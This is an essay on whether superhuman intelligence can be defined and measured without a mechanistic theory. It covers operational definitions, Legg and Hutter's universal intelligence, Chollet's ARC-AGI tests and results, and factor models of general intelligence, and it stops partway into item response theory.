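# Can Superhuman Intelligence Be Defined and Measured Without a Mechanistic Theory of It?

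## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Superhuman intelligence, or superintelligence, is intelligence that exceeds that of humans. Writers have discussed whether machines could have it since the 1960s, and people now claim that some real AI systems do, at least for particular kinds of work. Such claims have practical consequences because some of AI developers' safety rules take effect when a system reaches a stated level of ability. But there is no accepted mechanistic theory of intelligence, meaning an account of the parts and processes inside a person or a machine that produce intelligent performance. Can anyone define or measure superhuman intelligence before such a theory exists?

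The classic definition comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who described an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He gave no test for this, and the nearest thing to a measure in his discussion is monetary value. He started from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and proposed valuing the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, though he admitted that the value might be negative. His argument that such a machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" depends on only one intellectual activity, designing machines.

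Half a century later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. He left open how such an intellect would work internally. He also doubted that familiar scores would help, because learning that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455 would still give us no idea what it could do. So he listed six strategically important tasks, including hacking and technology research, and credited a system with a "superpower" if its skill at one of them substantially exceeded that of the rest of civilization combined. This sets a threshold but doesn't explain how to check whether a system has reached it.

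### Four claims

People who call a system superhuman may mean at least four things, each assuming more than the one before.

A task claim is the claim that a system beats humans at one specified task. Chess is the usual example, since Deep Blue and its successors outplay people at it and can do nothing else. The evidence is a record of games played under agreed rules. Good noted that a program might beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which he called a hollow victory. He suggested shuffling the back-rank pieces before each game so that memorized openings would be useless. Psychologists would call this a concern about validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. A win by a stored trap still supports the task claim, but anyone who wants to infer general skill at chess has to address the concern.

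A domain claim covers a whole field, such as mathematics. A system could prove theorems faster than any mathematician and still choose badly which conjectures to work on, so a domain claim needs an argument that the tested tasks represent the rest of the field. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, grades performance within a domain. "Weakly superhuman" means better than all humans most of the time and better than most humans all of the time, and "strongly superhuman" means better than all humans by a significant margin. The top grade, "optimal", is for performance that nothing can exceed. A perfect tic-tac-toe program is optimal even though it cannot beat a careful human, so a superhuman score is impossible on some tasks.

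A profile claim is the claim that a system is at least as good as humans on every ability in a list and better on some. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence, proposes such a list, with ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Its proposed method is to test a system on each faculty and plot the results against a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The claim that a system is at the 99th percentile on all ten would be a strong profile claim. The paper adds that even this result would call for further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

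A scalar claim is a claim that a system has more of a single quantity, called intelligence, than humans do. Plotting "intelligence" against time presupposes such a quantity, and so does saying that a model is smarter than any person alive. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this view of intelligence the linear model and reject it in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*.

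Let a system's scores on *n* abilities be *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and the human scores *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ. The profile claim is that *a*ᵢ ≥ *h*ᵢ for every *i*, and *a*ᵢ > *h*ᵢ for at least one. The scalar claim is that *f*(*a*) > *f*(*h*), where *f* is a function that turns a whole profile into one number. If the profile claim is true, every *f* that rises with each ability puts the system ahead. If the system is better at some abilities and worse at others, the verdict can depend on *f*. Suppose a system scores 9 and 3 on two abilities and a person scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, the system has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. If the second ability has twice the weight of the first, the person has the higher average, about 5.7 to 5. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that for any model that yields a precise score, another about as plausible will yield a very different one. They expect AI systems to have such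 uneven profiles, with superhuman performance in some areas and surprising errors in others.

Whether we need a mechanistic theory may therefore depend on the claim. We might need one for claims about intelligence itself but not for claims about chess.

### Definitions, measurements and scales

Defining a quantity means saying what it is, and measuring it means finding out how much of it a particular thing has. Each task depends on the other, which philosophers call the problem of coordination. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, gives the example of mass. Testing a theory of mass requires a reliable way to measure mass, but judging whether a measurement is reliable requires some theory of mass. Physicists resolved similar circularities gradually. People first ranked things from hot to cold by crude methods. Thermoscopes and then thermometers refined both the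 ranking and the idea of temperature, and better instruments allowed sharper tests of theory. Tal doubts that the same process will work for questionnaires about well-being. Intelligence raises a similar difficulty because it is also a construct, an attribute that a test is meant to measure but that nobody observes directly.

Measurements also differ in how much their numbers mean. On an ordinal scale, only the order matters. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), but the step from 3 to 4 need not match the step from 8 to 9, and any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal steps stand for equal amounts. The only changes it permits are multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, as in the conversion to Fahrenheit (°F = °C × 9/5 + 32). Ratios on an interval scale are not meaningful, because its zero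 is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example that an object at 60°C is not twice as hot as one at 30°C.

This matters for the definitions by Good and Bostrom. An ordinal scale is enough to show that one score exceeds another, but "greatly exceeds" and "far surpass" seem to require a meaningful size for the gap, which an ordinal scale does not provide. Averages also depend on the sizes of gaps. In the example above, the system scored 9 and 3, and the person scored 5 and 6. If the scores are merely ordinal, we can relabel the 9 as a 7, since it still ranks above the person's 5. The system's average then drops from 6 to 5, below the person's 5.5, although neither's performance has changed.

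What a system can do also differs from what it tends to do. A system may fail a test because it lacks the ability, because the prompt was poor, or because it had no access to a tool it needed. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a system's best performance through prompts, tools or training. Burnell and colleagues treat a system's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks, as separate from its cognitive abilities, and want evaluators to test both. They also warn that the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task. Whether one success in ten attempts shows an ability depends on the use, since that rate may be enough for finding a proof that a computer can check but would be disastrous for driving a car.

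### What a system computes and how

Much of the disagreement depends on a distinction that the neuroscientist David Marr drew in *Vision* (1982). Marr held that a full understanding of any information-processing device has three levels. The first is what the device computes and why that computation suits its purpose. The second is how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The third is the physical machinery. Marr's example was a cash register. It performs addition, which suits a shop because the total should not depend on the order of the goods. It might do this using decimal digits and carrying, and its parts may be gears or transistors. Two registers can perform the same computation but differ at the other two levels.

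A mechanistic theory belongs to Marr's two lower levels. Burnell and colleagues cite him when they explain that their ten faculties concern what a system accomplishes, whatever mechanism it uses. Marr's top level requires more than this, because he also wanted a theory that states the function and the reason for it. A list of successes does not supply that theory. Anyone can write one down for addition, but researchers have not agreed on any of those proposed for general intelligence.

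People who ask for a mechanistic theory do not always say what the theory should explain. A theory of human cognition would explain why people who do well on a test also do well elsewhere, but it might tell us little about a machine. A theory of the AI system could show whether an answer came from memory or from a general procedure, without settling how the system compares with a person. A theory of both would identify something that people and machines possess in different amounts. This last kind is the most ambitious, and it may be difficult because Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to artificial systems, which are likely to have processes that humans lack. Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require more understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. Recognizing such a machine once it exists might require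 less understanding, or a different kind.

### Which humans

"Superhuman" also needs a human standard, and the standards in use differ widely. The surveys that Bostrom reports in *Superintelligence* asked experts about machines that could carry out most professions at least as well as a "typical human". In a separate set of interviews, some researchers found the notion of a human level ill-defined or misleading. Burnell and colleagues would use a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Good's standard, "any man however clever", is much more demanding, as is the one in Bostrom (1998), *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which requires an intellect much smarter than "the best human brains in practically every field". Wilks (2019) quotes another version, "the best current human minds", from a definition that he says Bostrom concedes is vague.

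If a standard is set separately for each ability, there may be no one who meets all of it. The best mathematician, for example, is rarely also the best novelist. Even if the standard is only the median, just one person in 1,024 would exceed it on all of ten abilities that varied independently. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is higher, but it is still well below half. A system that exceeds the median on all ten has therefore done more than match the median adult.

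In 1998 Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one brain does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By 2014 he had added a higher threshold, matching the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and reserved "strong superintelligence" for systems vastly beyond that. A system could outdo every individual expert in a field and still fall short of what the field achieves with its journals, laboratories and division of labour.

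Tools further complicate the comparison between AI systems and people. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools, but concede that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. Their protocol gives human participants the same access to external tools as the systems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to using humans as the standard at all. They call "human-level" vague and shifting, and ask why apes, which presumably also have general intelligence, should not set the standard.

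### Four positions

There are four main answers to whether measurement needs a mechanistic theory.

- Intelligence is what a system does. A system is superhuman if it outperforms a stated group of people on stated tasks, and the procedure for establishing this supplies the definition. This is an operational definition, of the kind the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed for length.
- Intelligence is an underlying ability that researchers can infer from test scores. They treat it as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity in a statistical model (the factor model is the best known) that is meant to account for the pattern in the scores.
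- Measurement needs a theory, but a theory of abilities is enough. It has to say which abilities there are and how they relate to one another and to behaviour, and it can leave open what produces them.
- Measurement needs a mechanism. A score measures intelligence only if someone can explain how differences in intelligence, working through processes inside the test-taker, produce differences in the score.

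## Defining intelligence by what a system does

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman asked what we mean by the length of an object. To find a length, we lay a ruler along the object and count the divisions. Bridgman held that the word means this procedure and nothing more, writing that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009). The question was practical for him because his own experiments reached pressures at which every existing gauge failed. He was also thinking of Einstein. Physicists had long called distant events simultaneous without saying how anyone would check. When Einstein supplied a procedure, using light signals that meet midway between the events, they had to give up the idea of a single time for everyone. Bridgman thought physics would not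 have needed this revolution if they had asked about the procedure earlier.

In 1923, during a public quarrel over mental testing, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in the *New Republic* that intelligence is what the tests test. He meant this as a narrow starting definition that psychologists could widen as they learned more, though people now repeat it mostly as a joke about circularity.

He took up Bridgman's ideas only later, between 1930 and 1934, according to Verhaegh's *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*. His student S. S. Stevens went further. In two 1935 papers, he called on psychologists to define every concept by public, repeatable operations, and promised a "revolution that will put an end to the possibility of revolutions". Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, showed how this could work in a laboratory by measuring hunger as the time since an animal's last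 feeding. Tolman did not deny that hunger is a feeling, but an experimenter can control only the time since feeding.

In 1930 another psychologist, H. M. Johnson, applied the method to Fechner's law, which relates the size of a stimulus to a quantity that grows with its logarithm. Psychologists commonly took this quantity to be the intensity of the sensation. Johnson replied that the quantity is defined only by the operations that produce it. He argued that anyone who thinks it is also the intensity of an inner sensation would have to describe a second, independent way to measure that intensity, and then check that the two measurements agree.

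The same demand applies to machines. Suppose a system outperforms every person at every task anyone sets it, and a critic still denies that it is intelligent. If the critic can name a further observation that intelligence requires, testers can add it to the tests. Otherwise, the disagreement may be only about a word. A behavioural definition also ignores what a system consists of, which helps when comparing things as different as a person and a language model. For many purposes, behaviour is what we care about. Someone who wants to know whether a program can find flaws in a bank's software does not need to settle whether it truly thinks.

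### When a test cannot be wrong

The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out in 1972 that if a measuring procedure defines a concept, the procedure is valid by convention, so nobody can ask whether it is valid. For example, if we defined intelligence as shoe size, measuring shoe size would be a valid intelligence test.

A common problem in AI is that a developer accidentally trains a model on the answers to a test, and its score rises sharply. Nearly everyone would say that the test no longer works, but a strict operationalist seems committed to saying that the model has become more intelligent. The operationalist can avoid this conclusion by adding to the procedure a requirement that the test-taker has not seen the answers. But the natural reason to add that requirement rather than some other is that we had something in mind besides the score, and seeing the answers makes the score an unreliable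 sign of it.

Carl Hempel objected in 1966 that Bridgman's approach produces too many concepts. Bridgman accepted that different operations define different concepts. Astronomers cannot lay a ruler between stars, so their "length" is strictly a different concept from a carpenter's. Bridgman allowed the two to share a name if the procedures agree wherever both can be used, but only as a practical convenience. Hempel thought science would end up with endless concepts of length and temperature, when its aim is a simple and unified account of the world. The problem is worse for intelligence, because testers publish new tests all the time and each would define its own concept of intelligence.

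Bridgman never wanted such a strict doctrine. Verhaegh describes him as recommending an "attitude", and at a 1953 symposium Bridgman complained that he had created a Frankenstein. Later defenders of operational definitions have also given up the claim that the operations exhaust a term's meaning. The philosopher Uljana Feest argues that psychologists mostly used such definitions to state, partially and provisionally, which observations they would take as signs of what they were studying. Researchers can start an investigation with such a definition and revise it when the results look wrong.

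In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Hasok Chang explains how results can look wrong before anyone has a theory. We do many things with a concept besides measuring it. People knew how to melt iron before they could measure the heat required, and they knew that a steady fire makes a crucible hotter. A thermometer that conflicts with such knowledge is suspect, and chemists could fault the potter Josiah Wedgwood's kiln thermometer on these grounds before they agreed on a theory of temperature.

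Intelligence is also a concept in ordinary use. Teachers notice who picks up a new topic quickly, and managers learn whom to trust with an unfamiliar problem. If the top scorers on a new test could never learn anything, we would reject the test even if we knew nothing about brains. This answers Gillies, because a test can now be wrong, and partly answers Hempel, because several tests can count as signs of one thing. However, a high score is no longer enough to show that a system is intelligent, and people whose ordinary judgements differ may disagree about which tests to reject.

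### Universal intelligence

A definition can concern behaviour alone without naming any particular test. The best-known attempt comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, and found a common core in the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in a set E.

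Here π is the agent whose intelligence we want to measure. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. The agent can be a program or a human pressing buttons on a keyboard.

The environment, μ, is whatever the agent interacts with. At each step it sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this pattern. Legg and Hutter's example is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

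V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments where the total reward can never exceed 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. V is an expected reward, which matters because a good choice can turn out badly. In another of their examples, someone offers you a row of ten-dollar notes, one at a time, and gives you each one if you say yes. By the thirteenth note, you have good reason to say yes again, but this time you are shot for it. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter want to credit the player who chose well given the evidence, and an average over many environments does so.

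The set E contains every environment that stays within that reward limit and whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have equal weight, and the formula gives more weight to simple ones. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of program length.

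This weighting rewards agents for preferring simple explanations, as ordinary intelligence tests do. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Marking 10 as correct means treating the simpler rule as the better guess.

The formula does not refer to the agent's internal workings. Deep Blue gets a very low total because its skill at chess doesn't help it in any other environment, even a trivial one. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would rank above it. The highest-scoring agent is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every environment consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over all possible futures. The scale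 therefore has a maximum, and an agent's score does not depend on how other agents perform. An IQ score, by contrast, only compares a person with a population. Legg and Hutter think such a relative measure would be awkward for machines that might outperform one another by many orders of magnitude.

Legg and Hutter openly ignore mechanism. By their definition, even an impossibly large lookup table like the one the philosopher Ned Block imagined would count as intelligent if it performed well enough. To critics who say that a machine might perform well without understanding, they reply that if understanding affects performance in some well-defined situation, their formula already accounts for it, and if it never affects performance, it is irrelevant to what they want to measure.

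Nobody can calculate Υ, because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment and the sum has infinitely many terms. A practical test would have to sample environments and replace K with a measure that a computer can calculate. The C-Test, by José Hernández-Orallo, replaces K with a measure of complexity that also counts running time, and applies it to letter puzzles such as continuing the series a, d, g, j. Its puzzles are static, though, because the test-taker's answers never change what comes next.

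Legg and Hutter defend the gap between definition and test by comparing intelligence with randomness. If we defined a random sequence as one that passes some fixed list of tests, someone could build a patterned sequence that passes them all. They argue that it is better to define randomness properly and accept that every test for it is imperfect. This is a good answer to Gillies. It also means that universal intelligence is behavioural but not operational in Bridgman's sense, since no set of operations yields its value. Legg and Hutter could not say where humans fall on the scale. They thought a human might not rank very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specializes in processing information from human sense organs. The formula therefore defines what it would mean for a machine to exceed a person, but we cannot use it to determine whether any machine does.

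### How the ranking can reverse

Another problem is that a program's length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine, the idealized computer that runs the program. A task that takes one line of code in one language may take a page in another.

Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. On one reference machine, their shortest descriptions are 2 and 5 bits long, so A has weight 1/4 and B has weight 1/32. On another machine, the lengths are 5 and 2, so the weights swap. Agent 1's expected reward is 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B. Agent 2's is 0.5 in A and 0.9 in B. On the first machine, agent 1's total is 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/32, or about 0.228. The other totals are calculated the same way.

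| Reference machine | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First (A: 2 bits, B: 5 bits) | 0.228 | 0.153 |
| Second (A: 5 bits, B: 2 bits) | 0.053 | 0.241 |

Agent 1 is more intelligent on the first machine and agent 2 is more intelligent on the second, although neither agent has changed. In the first section, changing the weights on two abilities reversed the ranking of a person and a system. Choosing a reference machine is another way of choosing such weights.

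A theorem limits how much description lengths depend on the choice of machine. A program written for one machine will run on another if we add a translator, so switching machines can lengthen descriptions by at most the length of the translator. This limit is useful when descriptions run to millions of bits and the translator is short. It is less useful here, because each bit doubles or halves a weight, and a difference of 3 bits was enough to reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change. They hoped that the choice among simple reference machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they had no agreed way to identify the simplest machine.

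In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also proved that AIXI, the supposed ideal, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if its designer and its examiner use different reference machines. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

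An invented example shows why such results are possible. One environment gives the full reward to an agent that always presses the left button and nothing to any other agent. The reference machine describes this environment with the single bit 0, and every other description begins with a 1 followed by twenty zeros. This environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together weigh less than a millionth. An agent that only presses the left button therefore scores at least 0.5, and no other agent can beat it by even a millionth. Nobody would choose this machine, but the formula allows it, and excluding it requires deciding which environments matter. So the definition seems to depend on a judgment about what agents should be good at, even though it requires no theory of how they work.

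### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

Legg and Hutter don't count efficiency as part of intelligence. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. François Chollet, an AI researcher, based his definition on a different kind of efficiency in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. He argued that we can learn little about a system's intelligence from its skill at a task, because with enough training data or hand-written rules, a developer can build a system that excels at chess but cannot learn anything else.

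His full formula averages over many tasks and ways of practising them. Without those averages and their weights, each task contributes roughly

generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Generalization difficulty is high when the test situations differ greatly from those in practice. Priors are the share of a solution that the system had at the start, and experience is the amount of useful information that practice added. Suppose two systems reach the same skill after the same practice, on a task whose generalization difficulty is 0.6 for both. If the first has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, its result is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or 2. If the second has priors of 0.4 and the same experience, its result is 0.6 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2), or 1. An observer who watched only the practice and the test would see no difference between the two systems.

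Chollet also designed a test, now called ARC-AGI. In its first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers should not help much. To keep priors roughly equal, the puzzles assume only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry, which he expects every human test-taker to have.

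The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaces the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions. A player has to explore each game to learn how it works and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests, defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

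AI systems now do very well on the ARC-AGI tests. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 99.9% for that model, which also needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% by December. In that year's competition for systems that run offline, the winning score on ARC-AGI-3 was 72.56%. The competition's best score on the older ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

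The near-perfect scores, however, depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize tested Astra with two. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves. The 99.9% came from a harness that preserves the model's record of its reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. When testers limited reasoning to the medium setting, Astra's score fell to 38.6% with the standard harness but was still 98.4% with the other.

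OpenAI had run into this in July, as it describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and had beaten a Pokémon game, but it did badly on ARC-AGI-3. This puzzled OpenAI's researchers, who found that the score tripled when they let the model retain its reasoning and compress its history. In one game, it went from solving at most one level to solving all six.

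On Bridgman's strict view, the two harnesses measure different concepts, so it makes no sense to ask which score is Astra's real one. Hempel would call that absurd, and in practice nobody treats the scores that way. OpenAI's researchers doubted the low score because it did not fit with other things the model could do, which is the kind of check Chang describes. They had an interest in the higher score, but there is also an independent reason to prefer it. People who play these games remember what they were thinking on the previous move, so if the aim is to compare a system with people, a harness that discards most of the system's reasoning may be the unfair one.

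It is also unclear which system a score should be attributed to. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that uses a freely available language model and scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. On ARC-AGI-3, each agent tests guesses about a game with short bursts of moves and records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files it can consult later. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, with no single decisive component. A behavioural definition can attribute the score to the whole system, but some of the system's knowledge of how to explore a game came from its designer.

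### Can prior knowledge be judged from outside?

Chollet's definition requires an estimate of what a system knew beforehand, which a test score does not provide. He formalizes this prior knowledge by comparing the length of the shortest program that solves the task from scratch with the length of the shortest program that solves it using the system's initial state. The exact definition therefore depends on the system's internal state, and on the same kind of complexity that makes universal intelligence impossible to compute.

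ARC-AGI's choice of puzzles is meant to avoid the problem. This works well for people, since nearly all adults have the core knowledge and few have practised coloured-grid puzzles for years. It works less well for AI systems, because a developer can train a model on many similar puzzles, which gives it much more than core knowledge to draw on. Astra's small number of moves shows that it is efficient once a game starts, but not how much relevant practice it had before. The move count is therefore weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense than of skill at this kind of game.

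ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* treats efficiency as part of intelligence and plots each system's score against its cost per task. That cost covers running the system on the task but excludes the cost of what it learned earlier, so it can't replace a measure of that learning.

Another approach is to control what the system learns from. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only the puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Because we know almost exactly what this model learned from, its scores of 44% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 7% on the second may be better evidence of how efficiently it learns than a much higher score would be for a model trained on most of the internet. Vakde considers even the first version unsolved as a test of data efficiency, if we exclude large language models and systems that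 rely on masses of artificial puzzles or human-designed shortcuts.

A training history records what went into a system but can leave open how the system works, so it isn't a mechanistic theory. It may be enough for a rough comparison between two models, just as a teacher can discount a pupil's good mark after learning that the pupil had a private tutor. A precise comparison needs more, since two models could be trained on the same data and retain different things. Comparisons with people are harder still. A newborn has had no lessons but starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and it is unclear how to weigh that against a model's training data. So someone who defines intelligence as efficient learning needs to know more than how a system behaves in the test, though perhaps much less than a mechanistic theory would provide.

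### How people judge one another

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that current AI systems already have general intelligence. They say we infer other people's intelligence "from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*), without inspecting their brains. In their view, no single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates, and demanding more of a machine applies a double standard.

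Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in a summary for the University of California. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The third, which they call superhuman, requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They hold that leading language models already meet the first two, and they do not require the third for general intelligence, since few humans meet it.

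In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that inferring intelligence from behaviour is an inference to the best explanation, so it should use everything we know. When a person answers a hard question, we also know that the answer came from a human brain like our own. Maudlin says this is evidence and that considering it is not bias. He compares the inference to shopping for fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but it would no longer be enough if we learned that many people had spent years making convincing imitations, even though the apples looked the same as before.

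The disagreement depends on what "intelligence" refers to. If it refers to whatever happens in us when we solve problems, Maudlin is right that the origin of an answer matters, and that the same behaviour can be good evidence in one case and poor evidence in another. If it refers to the ability to solve problems, the origin matters only as a clue, though possibly an important one, to how the system will do on the next problem. A person who can pass a law exam can usually also follow an ordinary conversation about a contract, and we rely on that link without noticing. We have less reason to assume the same link in a machine. The argument from how we judge people therefore supports using behaviour as evidence of intelligence in machines too, but it doesn't show that the same amount of behaviour should be enough.

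Another reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), faults the comment for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Daniel Story, a commenter at Daily Nous, notices a similar shift. The comment first defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Later it calls the demand for a body anthropocentric, arguing that we would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence. But a definition that uses human tasks as its standard is already anthropocentric, and such an alien might not meet it.

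People who define intelligence by behaviour also disagree among themselves. Critics often say that children learn from far fewer examples than language models do. Chen and his co-authors answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took a single year. That is true of their skill at chess, but on Chollet's definition, if the two started out equal, the one who needed less practice is more intelligent. Both sides could agree on every game and every hour of practice and still disagree about which player is more intelligent. More data would not settle this, because the two sides use the word "intelligent" for different purposes.

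### Aircraft and the definition of flight

Perhaps we can do without a definition of intelligence. Vastola (2025), in *What is intelligence?*, reports a talk in which the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that we can see AI models improving without first defining it. He compared AI to early flight. The Wright brothers began with gliders, then flew a powered machine for tens and later hundreds of feet. By 1905 they were staying up for tens of minutes and covering tens of miles, and they never needed a precise definition of flying. A sceptic could have complained that their machine was clumsy, could not stay up as long as a bird and did not really fly, but the complaint would have made no difference. About ten years later, aircraft played a major part in the First World War.

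The comparison also suggests that we can recognize progress without a mechanistic theory. A spectator with a watch and a map could tell that the flights were getting longer while knowing nothing about lift. The Wrights had learned a good deal about lift by testing wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and this helped them build the machine, but nobody needed that knowledge to see that it had flown.

Vastola finds the argument reasonable but still thinks a definition is worth having, because it makes us say what we are looking for and what we care about. He prefers to treat intelligence as a matter of degree and stop looking for a threshold. He also borrows the physicist Max Tegmark's analogy of an "athletic quotient" that would predict the winner of every Olympic event. No such number exists, because someone strong enough to lift 500 kilograms is probably too bulky to win at gymnastics.

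Early aviation had an advantage here because distance and duration already had units, so nobody disputed which of two flights was longer. For AI, the nearest equivalents are records at particular tasks. The comparison with aviation works well for those records, but less well for claims about intelligence as a whole. A modern airliner is faster than any bird and can carry hundreds of people across an ocean, but it cannot land on a branch. We can say all of this precisely without a definition of flight, and need one only to decide whether the airliner is better at flying than the bird.

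## Inferring an underlying ability from test scores

An "athletic quotient" cannot work, because some athletic abilities hinder others. Mental abilities tend to go together, at least in people. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared pupils' marks in classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical ability and how finely they could distinguish pitch. Pupils who did well on one measure tended to do well on the rest. The correlations ranged from 0.40 for music and pitch to 0.83 for classics and French, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

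Spearman's explanation was that all the measures draw on one general ability, which psychologists now call *g*. Later researchers found positive correlations in nearly every collection of mental tests that people take. If Spearman was right, intelligence is a latent variable that underlies test scores and is distinct from any of them. A test can then measure intelligence incorrectly, which a strict operational definition rules out.

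### The factor model

With one general ability, the model is

score = loading × ability + error.

The score is a person's result on one test, in standard deviations above or below the average. Ability is the person's level of *g*, also in standard deviations from the average, and it is the same for every test. Each test has its own loading, which is the strength of its link to *g*. The error is everything else that affects the score, including luck and any skill used only on that test.

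Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8. Someone whose ability is 1.5 standard deviations above average should score about 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2, standard deviations above average. Ability accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in scores. If a reasoning test has a loading of 0.7, the two tests should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, because ability is the only thing they have in common.

The data can contradict this model. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each split, multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other should give the same result, because under the model each result is the product of the same four loadings. For classics, French, mathematics and music, Spearman's figures give 0.42, 0.40 and 0.42. Larger collections of tests usually need further factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, alongside *g*. In people,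 *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

The error term also helps with contaminated tests. If a developer trains an AI model on the answers to one test, only that score rises, so the factor model attributes most of the rise to error. This doesn't work if the developer trains on the answers to all the tests, because the scores then rise together.

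### The item response model

For single questions, with answers that are right or wrong, psychologists use item response theory. Its two-parameter model is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × (ability − difficulty))).

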